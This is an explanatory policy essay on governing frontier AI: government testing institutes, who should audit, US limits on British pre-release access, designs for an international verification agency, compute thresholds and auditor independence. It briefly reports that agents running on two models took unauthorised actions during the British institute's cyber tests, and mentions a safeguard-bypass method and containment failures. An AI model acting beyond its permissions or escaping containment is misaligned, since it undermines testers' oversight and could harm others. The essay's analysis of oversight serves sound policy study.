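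These results show why government testers need to compare their methods. If two institutes use different settings, they can get different answers about the same model, and neither government can safely rely on the other's result. The results would not help anybody choose a safe model, and with so few models tested, they may not apply to others. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published shared guidance, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which covers how to track results and debug an evaluation.

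### Which checks belong to governments?

Governments also have to decide which checks to carry out themselves in other dangerous industries. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine inspection systems, eight American and one European. It split each audit into designing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it, then looked at who did each part.

For devices that emit radio signals, private firms collect and judge the evidence, and the government supervises the firms. In aviation, public officials are heavily involved in all three tasks. Stein and colleagues think the difference comes mainly from what they call criticality. Governments tend to do more when outsiders could suffer severe harm, the risks are poorly understood, a company's claims are expensive to check and the evidence is sensitive. They also do more when a few companies dominate the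 market, because there are then fewer products to inspect.

Stein and colleagues rated each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on these and a few related factors. They also estimated how many auditing staff an American public body would need by scaling the staffing of each industry's regulator to an AI industry worth $25 billion a year.

| Industry | Average rating | Public staff, scaled to AI |
|---|---|---|
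| Nuclear cybersecurity | 2.7 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 2.4 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 2.3 | 100–200 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 1.9 | 250–400 |
| Financial securities | 1.5 | Under 30 |
| Accounting | 1.4 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.4 | Under 30 |
| Advanced AI | 1.7–2.9 | Hundreds, if the risks are high |

For AI, they recommend that public bodies do the tests that concern critical risks, use sensitive information and need deep access to a model. Private firms under public supervision could check how a company is run, do most of the security audits and run standard benchmarks. For example, if a developer claims that its model can't help with a serious cyberattack, a government institute would test the version without safeguards, and a private auditor would check whether the company had followed its own release rules.

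Governments could also appoint private specialists, as the AI Office can. These auditors would not depend on the developer for their next contract, and the government would not have to employ every expert permanently.

This division seems sensible, but the comparison supports it less firmly than a reader might conclude from the numbers. The rating for AI ranges from just above financial securities to above nuclear cybersecurity, so someone who thinks AI's risks are modest could use the same method to justify leaving nearly everything to private firms. Stein and colleagues also describe what governments do but don't measure whether it works. Aviation is one of their examples of heavy public involvement, yet the American regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people.

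They admit their staffing figures are rough, but the figures help in judging whether plans for testing are realistic. They expect some tests to need up to a dozen people for a single threat. CAISI's $10 million a year would pay 200 people only $50,000 each, with nothing left for computers.

A better argument for public testing comes from the history of these industries. In several of them, including aviation and medicine, officials learned from their access to companies, wrote clearer standards and later handed some of the work to private auditors. Private auditors also learn from their access, but they don't always share what they learn. If governments test AI models now, they will be better able to judge which tests they can safely hand over later.

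### When another government cuts off access

Almost all of this testing depends on access to the models, and most of the leading ones belong to American companies. In 2026 the American government twice showed that it could decide who gets that access.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone instead of sorting its customers by nationality. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

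The US government cited national security for its directive but gave no details, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic halts foreign access to advanced AI models on US govt's directive* (2026). Anthropic understood the reason to be a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and thought the government had misunderstood how serious the method was.

The British institute had tested both models before release, a minister told the House of Lords (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It could have helped to settle the dispute over the safeguards, but the order, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for foreign testers.

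The second restriction affected the institute directly. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute early access, the first time it had left the institute out. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told Parliament that no organisation outside the United States had access, but this does not explain the restriction. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, yet the institute could still test it.

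The reason became clearer three weeks later, on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until American authorities had tested them, according to reports in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. An American official justified the request by saying "they're American companies and this has been our policy" for every new frontier model.

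The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its policy, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that the institute could again test models before release. He partly credited a summit that King Charles had held with technology executives. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

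Supporters of public testing can reply that Britain should require access by law instead of relying on voluntary agreements. In August 2026 Narayan defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a legal requirement, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). A law would help if a company were reluctant to give access, but much less if a foreign government stood in the way. If Britain or the EU demanded access to a model and the United States forbade it, the developer could obey both only by keeping the model off the British or EU market.

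Institutes can also test models with public weights, and nobody can easily withdraw that access. In 2026 the British institute found that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. A government can learn from such tests what criminals can already run on their own computers, but it gets no early warning about a closed model that a company is about to release.

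### Countries without an institute

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten countries besides Britain, so most countries have none. The UN panel found that most countries also lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Poorer countries can't simply copy Britain, whose institute struggles to keep its access to models even with the largest budget in the field.

A government could rely on other governments' results. Britain and Australia agreed in May 2026 to share findings on AI capabilities and allowed for staff exchanges, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Sharing takes few resources, but a country that only receives results has to accept the sender's choice of which risks and languages to test. The sender may also withhold its most sensitive findings.

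A shared facility would give these countries a larger role. Several governments could pay for secure computers and a permanent team of engineers, and each could send specialists with their own tests. Kenya, which wrote tasks for the joint exercise, could then run them on a leading model and repeat them after an update. The AI Office already works a little like this, since 27 countries share one evaluator and none needs to build its own.

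Sharing could also make testing safer. According to eWeek, agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions during the British institute's own cyber tests. The institute found no resulting harm outside the tests, but similar actions at a poorly protected laboratory might cause some. A few well-defended facilities would probably be safer than dozens of cheap ones, and there would be fewer places from which a model could leak.

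The host country could still refuse visas to some testers or stop work during a diplomatic dispute, and the developer's home government could order the company not to take part. A shared facility would be dependable only if the countries where developers are based promised access in advance and made that promise hard to withdraw.

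## The case for an international agency that verifies

Governments could make a promise of access harder to withdraw by writing it into a treaty. Some people want a treaty that goes much further, setting a common limit on AI and creating an agency to check that states keep to it. They doubt that anything weaker would restrain countries that distrust each other.

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would let its companies train a model above a certain size. Even if American auditors checked American companies carefully, officials in Beijing would have little reason to believe them, because the auditors need a licence from Washington. American officials would be just as wary of Chinese auditors. Each government might be happy to keep the limit if the other did, but neither would want to be the only one keeping it, so both have a reason to cheat early if they can't check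 on each other.

An agency wouldn't have to catch every breach to change this, but it would have to catch a serious one soon enough for the other side to respond. If a secret training run gave one side a two-year lead before anybody noticed, the side that kept the treaty would be worse off for having signed it. If inspectors found the run after two weeks, with most of the training still to do, the cheating side would have gained very little. Much of the argument about an AI agency therefore concerns how quickly inspectors could detect a breach.

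### Inspecting facilities, as with nuclear power

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the model that politicians mention most. A state that accepts the agency's full safeguards declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors compare the declaration with the operators' records, measure samples of the material, and install cameras and seals to detect any movement between visits. If the figures don't match, the agency asks for an explanation. If the state can't give a satisfactory one, the agency's board of governors, which represents member states, can report it to the UN Security Council.

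Each state would tell an AI agency of this kind how many advanced AI chips it has, which data centres house them and what every large training run is for. Inspectors would compare the chips' serial numbers with the manufacturers' sales records, check the data centres' logs and install sealed meters. They would ask about a thousand missing chips much as nuclear inspectors would ask about a few missing kilograms of plutonium.

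The IAEA's history suggests how such an agency could fail. Until the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, part of it at a research centre that inspectors regularly visited to check declared material. Governments responded in 1997 with an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit places a state has not declared, but it applies only in states that accept it.

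The inspectors in North Korea did their job, but that did not stop the country from building a bomb. In 1992 they found that their samples did not match what it had declared about its plutonium. The agency asked to visit two more sites, North Korea refused, and its board reported the refusal to the Security Council. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

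An AI agency would also have to inspect powerful countries, above all the United States and China, which build most of the leading AI models. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept full safeguards, but exempts these two and the three other countries it recognises as nuclear powers. The United States and China can also each veto any action by the Security Council, so reporting either country to the Council would achieve little.

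### Certifying regulators, as in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization sets minimum standards and audits whether each country's aviation authority can enforce them, but it does not inspect airlines. Governments decide what to do about an authority that can't enforce the standards. In May 2021, American officials judged Mexico's authority inadequate under the international standards. Mexican airlines could not add new flights to the United States until September 2023, which gave Mexico a good reason to fix the problem.

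*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) adapts this system to AI. Under its proposal, an International AI Organization would agree minimum standards, and each member would write them into its own law and appoint a regulator to apply them to companies. The organisation would then examine the regulator and certify the jurisdiction as a whole, not individual companies or models.

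Members would apply pressure through trade, which would not require a Security Council vote. They would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export AI chips to those jurisdictions. Companies there would lose customers and supplies, so they would have a reason to lobby their government for better regulation.

| | Nuclear model | Aviation model |
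|---|---|---|
| What does a state open to the agency? | Its chips, data centres and records of training | Its laws and the work of its regulator |
| Who examines the developer? | International inspectors | The national regulator |
| What would reveal a breach? | A mismatch between the declaration and the facilities | A regulator that lacks the power, staff or will to enforce the rules |
| Who imposes a penalty? | States, through the agency's board or the Security Council | Other members, by restricting trade |
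| How might a state cheat? | By hiding a facility | By protecting a favoured company |

The aviation design is easier to accept because foreign officials would rarely enter a company. It would also need a much smaller agency. But it relies on national regulators, and rival governments distrust each other's regulators for the same reason they distrust each other's auditors. The design would suit a group of broadly friendly countries better than it would suit the United States and China.

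Even friendly regulators make mistakes, and certification can spread them to other countries. Authorities around the world relied on the American certificate for the Boeing 737 MAX. After the second crash, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did, which shows that a country can stop relying on another's certificate without waiting for an international body. But everyone could see the crash, whereas if a regulator ignored an illegal training run, other countries might see no sign of it.

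Trade restrictions raise practical problems too. Customs officers can't easily tell whether a company designed a car part with a forbidden model, and a country that shut out American AI would give up most of the best systems. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, in a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), suggest a simpler version that would not need American or Chinese agreement. India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa, the EU's members and others would together open their markets only to developers that accept testing before release and independent audits. Few companies would want to lose all those customers. However, a developer could still build a more dangerous model and use it only in its own laboratory.

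### How inspectors would look for a secret training run

A government that wanted to train a large model in secret would need chips, a building, electricity and skilled people. Verification involves looking for each of these.

An agency could track chips from the factory to the data centre to the scrapyard. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so new ones would be fairly easy to register. Chips sold before the treaty would be harder, because nobody has a complete list of where they went and smugglers have moved some across borders.

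Inspectors could work alongside the staff at declared sites. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that they question employees, examine hardware by hand and review digital records, as inspectors already do at banks and nuclear power plants. It compares hiding an unapproved training run from them to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. That seems about right for a declared data centre, but inspectors there would not see a training run at a secret one.

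Technical monitoring would cover the time between visits. Electricity meters show how heavily a site's chips are being used. Network sensors can help distinguish training, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange data, from answering customers' questions, which small groups of chips can do separately. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check which model the chips trained. Chips would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model during training. The developer would later produce a record of the whole run, and inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen steps to see whether the results matched the fingerprints. A developer that had secretly trained a different model would struggle to invent a matching record.

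Inspectors could do this on secure computers inside the developer's building, so the model would never leave. But the method requires chips that nobody has tampered with, and identical calculations can give slightly different answers on different machines. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, so that an agency wouldn't have to rely on any one method.

Whistleblowers can reveal things that meters would not detect. A large secret run would involve engineers, managers, builders and electricity suppliers, and one of them might talk if the agency offered protection, money and perhaps a new home abroad. The governments that signed November's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* promised secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers (Government.nl, 2026). Employees in a dictatorship would take a much bigger risk by talking, and a government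 running a secret project would choose its staff carefully.

States would also use their own intelligence. Satellites can photograph a new data centre, its power lines and its cooling equipment. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in 1972, each promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance. American satellite pictures helped the IAEA decide which sites in North Korea to ask about. Intelligence can be badly wrong, as it was about Iraq's weapons in 2003, so an agency would need to send its own inspectors.

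Combining these methods makes detection more likely. If four of them each had an even chance of detecting a secret run, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that all four would miss it would be about 6% (0.5⁴). But their failures would often be related. A state that bought unregistered chips and put them in an undeclared building would evade the register, the inspectors and the meters, so detection would depend on whistleblowers and intelligence.

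### What the number of chips reveals

Many proposed limits are based on the number of operations, or individual calculations, used to train a model, which is much easier to measure than how dangerous the model is. The proposed FRONTIER Act, for instance, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Suppose one chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, but the developer gets only 40% of that because chips often wait for data. Each chip then does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and 100,000 chips do 4 × 10¹⁹. They would reach 10²⁶ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take about 290 days.

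An inspector could use these figures to decide how often to visit. A site with 10,000 chips could not finish a run of that size by itself within six months, but a site with 100,000 chips could finish six in that time, so yearly visits there would be almost pointless and the agency would need continuous records. The IAEA plans its inspections similarly. It aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, but allows a year for low-enriched uranium because a state would need longer to turn that into a bomb.

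The inspector would also have to look beyond one building, because ten sites with 10,000 chips each could reach the limit in about 29 days if the developer could link them efficiently. If a country declared 100,000 chips and inspectors found only 90,000, the missing 10,000 could complete a secret run in about 290 days, so the agency would have about that long to find them. They would be difficult to spot from the air. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, 10,000 chips need 14 megawatts, no more than some factories, while a site with 100,000 would need 140 megawatts.

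Counting chips gives only the maximum computation a developer could have used for training. The developer may have used the 100,000 chips that month to answer customers' questions, and inspectors would need the logs and network data to find out. The maximum also depends on technical details that a developer can change. If engineers switched to a less precise number format that doubled each chip's speed, the training run on 100,000 chips would take about two weeks instead of a month.

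Better algorithms cause a more serious problem. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years later using an eighth as many.

| Chips | Days to perform 10²⁶ operations | Days to match the same model two years later |
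|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 290 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 2,900 | 360 |

The later run would use only 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, so it would be legal under a limit of 10²⁶. Inspectors could truthfully report that every state had obeyed the limit even as developers built the models it was meant to prevent. The agency could lower the limit every year, but it would then have to watch far more buildings and would start to catch universities and ordinary businesses. It could also base the limit on what models can do, which is more closely tied to the danger, but tests may miss some of a model's abilities. A sensible treaty would probably use the amount of computing to decide which projects to examine and tests to decide which to stop, and would let a technical committee change both criteria without ratifying the treaty again.

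### What leaders, legislators and scientists asked for in 2026

The political proposals of 2026 are much vaguer than these designs. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of Finland published on 21 September, the signatories ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution". They want it to be able to set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

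Each of these verbs allows for weaker action. An institution could "enable" verification by publishing methods for national institutes to use, and states could meet without stopping anything. Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the signatories created no agency and set no thresholds. They also asked companies to adopt mandatory testing before release, which is a little odd because most of the signatories lead governments that could propose a law requiring it.

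The vagueness helped them collect signatures. The 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and by the end of October more than 30 leaders had endorsed the text. Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, told Politico that he would prefer something like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that people would not reject the idea just because it involved the UN. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, thought the G7 and G20 might be more focused, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

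On 26 September Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, asked the General Assembly to consider "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". As The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* explains, a framework convention sets out broad principles and creates institutions, as the UN's climate convention did. Governments can add detailed obligations later, quickly or slowly. The Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came two years after the framework convention on ozone. The climate convention took five years to produce its first binding targets for rich countries, and the United States never ratified them.

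Balakrishnan thought that countries might also need an institution for AI with some of the functions of the IAEA and of the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards. He did not want it to try to stop AI development, and thought that great-power rivalry and the money at stake made stopping impossible. According to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, he said the basic problem was a lack of trust between countries and suggested starting with a shared scientific understanding of the risks, comparable tests and quick reports of serious incidents across borders. This order is realistic, but he did not explain how countries would move from sharing test results to accepting inspectors.

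He was not alone in wanting a treaty. President Erdoğan of Türkiye had called for a UN convention on AI four days earlier, according to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). A discussion paper, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, had already proposed a convention with separate protocols for particular dangers. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, which opened for signature in 2024, shows the risk of stopping at the framework. Its members report on what they have done to comply, but lawyers quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* said it had no strict criteria for enforcement.

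Parliamentarians for Global Action, a cross-party network of legislators, has endorsed Singapore's idea. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed its declaration, according to Biometric Update. They want the General Assembly to pass a resolution starting negotiations on a treaty, and they want parliaments to have a formal role in shaping and scrutinising it. They argue that the countries that build frontier models cannot be the only ones responsible for them, since other countries are putting the same models into public services and critical infrastructure. The signatories can't commit their governments to anything, but many parliaments have to approve treaties, so involving them early would be useful.

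The scientists' open letter of 13 October is narrower and more practical. Around 400 researchers from 34 countries signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026) sets out their three main demands. Companies that develop models capable of cyberattacks should contain them much more securely. Governments should create an international body, with experts in AI and security, to set standards for running models connected to the internet. Companies should report containment failures to this body, and eventually to the public.

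For now, the signatories think the safest course is to disconnect these models from outside networks altogether. An inspector could check compliance by looking for cables and radio equipment, without having to judge what the models can do. Disconnection would be expensive for developers, because many agents need the internet to be useful.

The letter also describes some of the recent incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign the letter, but his view of the incidents is somewhat similar. He considers them mainly failures of engineering, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Someone who agrees with him could still support common standards for containment,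 because such standards would prevent bad engineering.

None of these proposals sets a numerical limit that inspectors could check. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* describes an earlier statement in which more than 200 prominent people called for clear and verifiable limits, with strong enforcement, to be in operation by the end of 2026. They did not say what the limits should be. In late November 2026, legislators were still asking for negotiations to begin.

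### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a much more specific proposal in November 2025. Their draft agreement aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. Its limits are so strict because the researchers think a mistake with such a system could kill everyone.

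A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the limit in the example above. Developers would have to declare runs above 10²² operations and let inspectors monitor them. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than about 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI systems that the coalition's members considered safe.

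The small size of the permitted clusters makes sense. At the speeds assumed earlier, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a person with a few chips would pose little threat. A data centre with 100,000 chips could perform them in seven hours. Inspectors could not visit in time, so the draft requires them to track the chips and monitor how their owners use them.

The researchers also recognize that better algorithms would undermine a fixed limit. They would therefore ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, including some work on more efficient training. This is logical but much harder to enforce than a limit on chips. Theoretical research uses no detectable electricity, so governments would need to watch people as well as machines. Even someone who accepts the danger might reasonably worry about giving states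 that power.

They believe the agreement could prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but admit that further progress in AI could make it less effective and that the political will does not yet exist. The draft has the opposite problem to the Call for Control, because it specifies exactly what inspectors would check, but no government has agreed to let them in.

### Hidden software and exposed secrets

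Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that software is easier to hide than uranium. A state needs a large industrial plant to enrich uranium, and the IAEA assumes that a state could make a bomb once it has highly enriched uranium containing about 25 kilograms of uranium-235. A finished AI model fits on a few disks, and someone can copy it without removing the original.

Supporters reply that training a frontier model still requires an industrial-scale facility, which answers half of the criticism. An agency could plausibly enforce a limit on training new models as long as training needs tens of thousands of chips. But it could not verify that a state had deleted an old model, or that criminals had stopped using one whose developer had published the weights. The case for an agency is therefore strongest before a dangerous model exists, and it weakens each year as the computing power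 needed to build one falls.

Inspection could also expose secrets. A skilled inspector who read a company's training records might learn how to build a better model, and some inspectors would probably report to their own country's intelligence service. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that governments should carefully weigh the risks of cooperating with rivals, though it considers verification research one of the more suitable areas for cooperation.

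Cold War negotiators dealt with a similar fear. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah. They checked vehicles leaving the gates that were large enough to carry a banned missile, but could not move freely around the workshops. An AI agency could try to do the same with meters and secure computers that show inspectors only whether a site has kept the rule. The comparison makes verifying AI look a little easier than it is, because anyone can measure a missile's length at the gate. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for a training run without seeing more than the developer would like.

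### Washington, Beijing and the bodies that already exist

A limit on frontier AI would mean little without the United States and China, and neither has signed the Call for Control. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed either when the Call came out.

American hostility goes beyond President Trump's speech to the General Assembly. His administration's AI Action Plan says that many international efforts promote burdensome regulation or reflect the influence of Chinese companies. China is friendlier to international bodies, at least in public. In July 2025 its premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and share the technology more widely. Supporting that kind of body does not mean China would let foreign inspectors count its chips.

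Supporters can point out that the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals in 1987. Countries negotiate about weapons because they are rivals. Stubb argues that guardrails would be in the interests of both the United States and China, and on 20 September senior American and Chinese officials pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The Center for American Progress thinks the two countries could give researchers more time to learn how to control AI. China already requires companies to register and test their models, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes, so its regulators would have something to declare. These are reasons to think an agreement is possible, but they don't show that it is close.

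The United States might be able to slow AI development without an agreement with China, but only while it keeps its lead. *America First*, by mtslive, suggests that only one country can build a frontier model and asks whether that country could slow down by itself. If only one country can, an American law would achieve much of what a treaty would, without the diplomacy. But the British institute found the best open models only months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability, so a pause that relied on the lead might have to end after a few months.

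Countries without frontier developers have a different worry, that safety rules will become an excuse to keep poorer countries out. Pakistan supported calls to slow frontier AI, but warned at the General Assembly that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with peaceful nuclear power to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. An AI agency could offer something similar, such as access to tested models and shared computers, and would probably need to do so to get most UN members to join.

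Some governments would rather strengthen the bodies they have. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the European Commission's work on technology, thinks the EU's AI Act is enough to deal with rogue AI systems. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said in July that countries can protect children without waiting for all 193 members to agree on a global structure (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

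The Paris Declaration follows this approach. The leaders of nine countries and nine companies signed it on 9 November. They included Britain, France and Japan, which had been missing from the Call, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publish the less sensitive results in a standard format, and to recognise the existing network of government institutes as a way of making tests more comparable. Developers also committed to mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. The signatories would explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help. The declaration did not create an agency or give anyone the right to inspect data centres.

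That seems sensible for most of what the signatories want. Institutes can compare tests and companies can report accidents without a treaty, and they could start next month. But neither the American nor the Chinese government has signed the declaration, and the network of institutes has no Chinese member. If the two governments ever agree on a limit, neither will be able to use better test reports from London and Paris to find out what is running in the other's data centres.

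## Whether auditors can be independent of the companies they examine

A private auditor often has reason to please the developer it examines, because the developer may be its client, its host and its only source of evidence. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre would have no such reason to please the centre's owner. Most supporters of auditing admit that private auditors face this problem, but they disagree about whether better rules can solve it or whether anyone who needs a company's cooperation will eventually treat that company leniently.

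How independent an auditor is depends on who makes five decisions:

- Who chooses the auditor?
- Who pays?
- Who sets the scope, meaning what the auditor examines and with what access?
- Who may delete text from the report before publication?
- Who can dismiss the auditor, or decline to invite it back?

A developer that makes all five decisions has in effect hired a consultant. Taking one decision away from the developer may not help much. If a government paid the auditor, for example, the developer could still limit the audit to its safest model.

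The best evidence that these decisions affect what auditors report comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires factories that could pollute heavily to have an environmental audit every year. Under the original system, each factory chose and paid an auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. An auditor who reported a violation could expect the factory to hire another auditor the next year.

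Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to the new system, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors.

In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were close to the engineers'.

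The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors knew what number the factory needed. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Those who worked in both systems were more honest in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest people.

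The factories with more honest auditors also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for the whole state.

The researchers changed who chose the auditor, who paid and who checked the work all at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. A government that only paid auditors from a central pool might not get the full effect.

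### Why AI is a harder case

Gujarat's auditors shared hundreds of factories, but there are only a few frontier developers and a few organisations that can examine them. If each developer were assigned one of four auditors at random every year, an auditor that upset a developer would have a 76% chance of examining it again within five years (1 − 0.75⁵). The developer couldn't take away the auditor's fee, but its staff could be slow and unhelpful on the next visit, and it could still offer the auditor's employees well-paid jobs.

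A random draw also doesn't match auditors' skills to the work, so experts in the inner workings of models might be assigned to check who can enter a data centre. With so few auditors, a public body would probably do better to choose a suitable team for each audit and rotate the teams.

Repeat checks would also be harder. A second engineer can measure the concentration of dust from a chimney, but much of an AI audit depends on judgement, such as deciding whether a training method rewards deception, and two careful auditors could disagree. A supervisor could still repeat the measurable parts, such as by rerunning a test, if the developer gave it access to the same model.

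The factories had to be audited, and the regulator could close those that broke the law. Most AI developers can refuse an auditor they don't like. Random assignment would therefore need a law requiring audits, as Illinois law will from 2028. Honest reports would change a company's behaviour only if somebody acted on them.

The lesson about incentives applies more easily to AI. The same professionals reported different numbers depending on who chose and paid them. AI auditors may be unusually principled, and some refuse fees, but it would be unwise to design a system that relies on this.

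### What the United States changed after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so Andersen risked losing more than the audit fee if it upset Enron's managers. Andersen's staff destroyed documents about Enron, and the firm collapsed in 2002.

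The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, moved the power to hire, pay and dismiss a listed company's auditor from its managers to an audit committee of independent directors. Auditors may no longer sell their audit clients most kinds of consulting. The partner in charge must hand over to another after five years, and senior members of the audit team must wait a year before taking a top financial job with the client. Securities rules also require a company that changes its auditor to disclose publicly whether the two had disagreed, which makes it harder to dismiss an auditor quietly over a disagreement.

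Accountants had mostly supervised themselves until then. Congress gave that job to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which gets its money mainly from fees on listed companies, not from the auditors it inspects. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years.

Congress left companies paying for their own audits, which may be one reason the results are mixed. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that 46% of the audits they reviewed lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. Inspectors deliberately choose riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower, but 46% is still a poor result after two decades of supervision. But nobody could have produced such a figure before the board existed.

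### An overseer for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would have the final say over its standards, but the body could change its methods as quickly as a private organisation. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, so that a developer couldn't shop around for the easiest terms. People moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before working on an audit.

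If the overseer copied the accounting board, its inspectors would read the auditors' working papers for a sample of finished audits. Suppose an auditor had concluded that a model couldn't help with a serious cyberattack. The inspectors would check how long the testers had tried to get such help and whether they had used a version without safeguards. They would also compare the published report with the first draft to see whether an important finding had disappeared after the developer read the draft.

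No such body currently inspects AI auditors. Avani Desai asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" in a Fortune commentary, *Schellman CEO* (2026). Her firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from formal accreditation, but her main example is a good one. An evaluator that helped to design a developer's safety controls might later report favourably on them, and the reader might never learn about the earlier work.

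An overseer can itself lose its independence. The audit firm KPMG hired people from the accounting board and used confidential information about the board's planned inspections to improve the files for the audits that would be inspected. In 2019, KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty. Political pressure is also a risk, because the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's members and can remove them, as it did with the chair in 2021.

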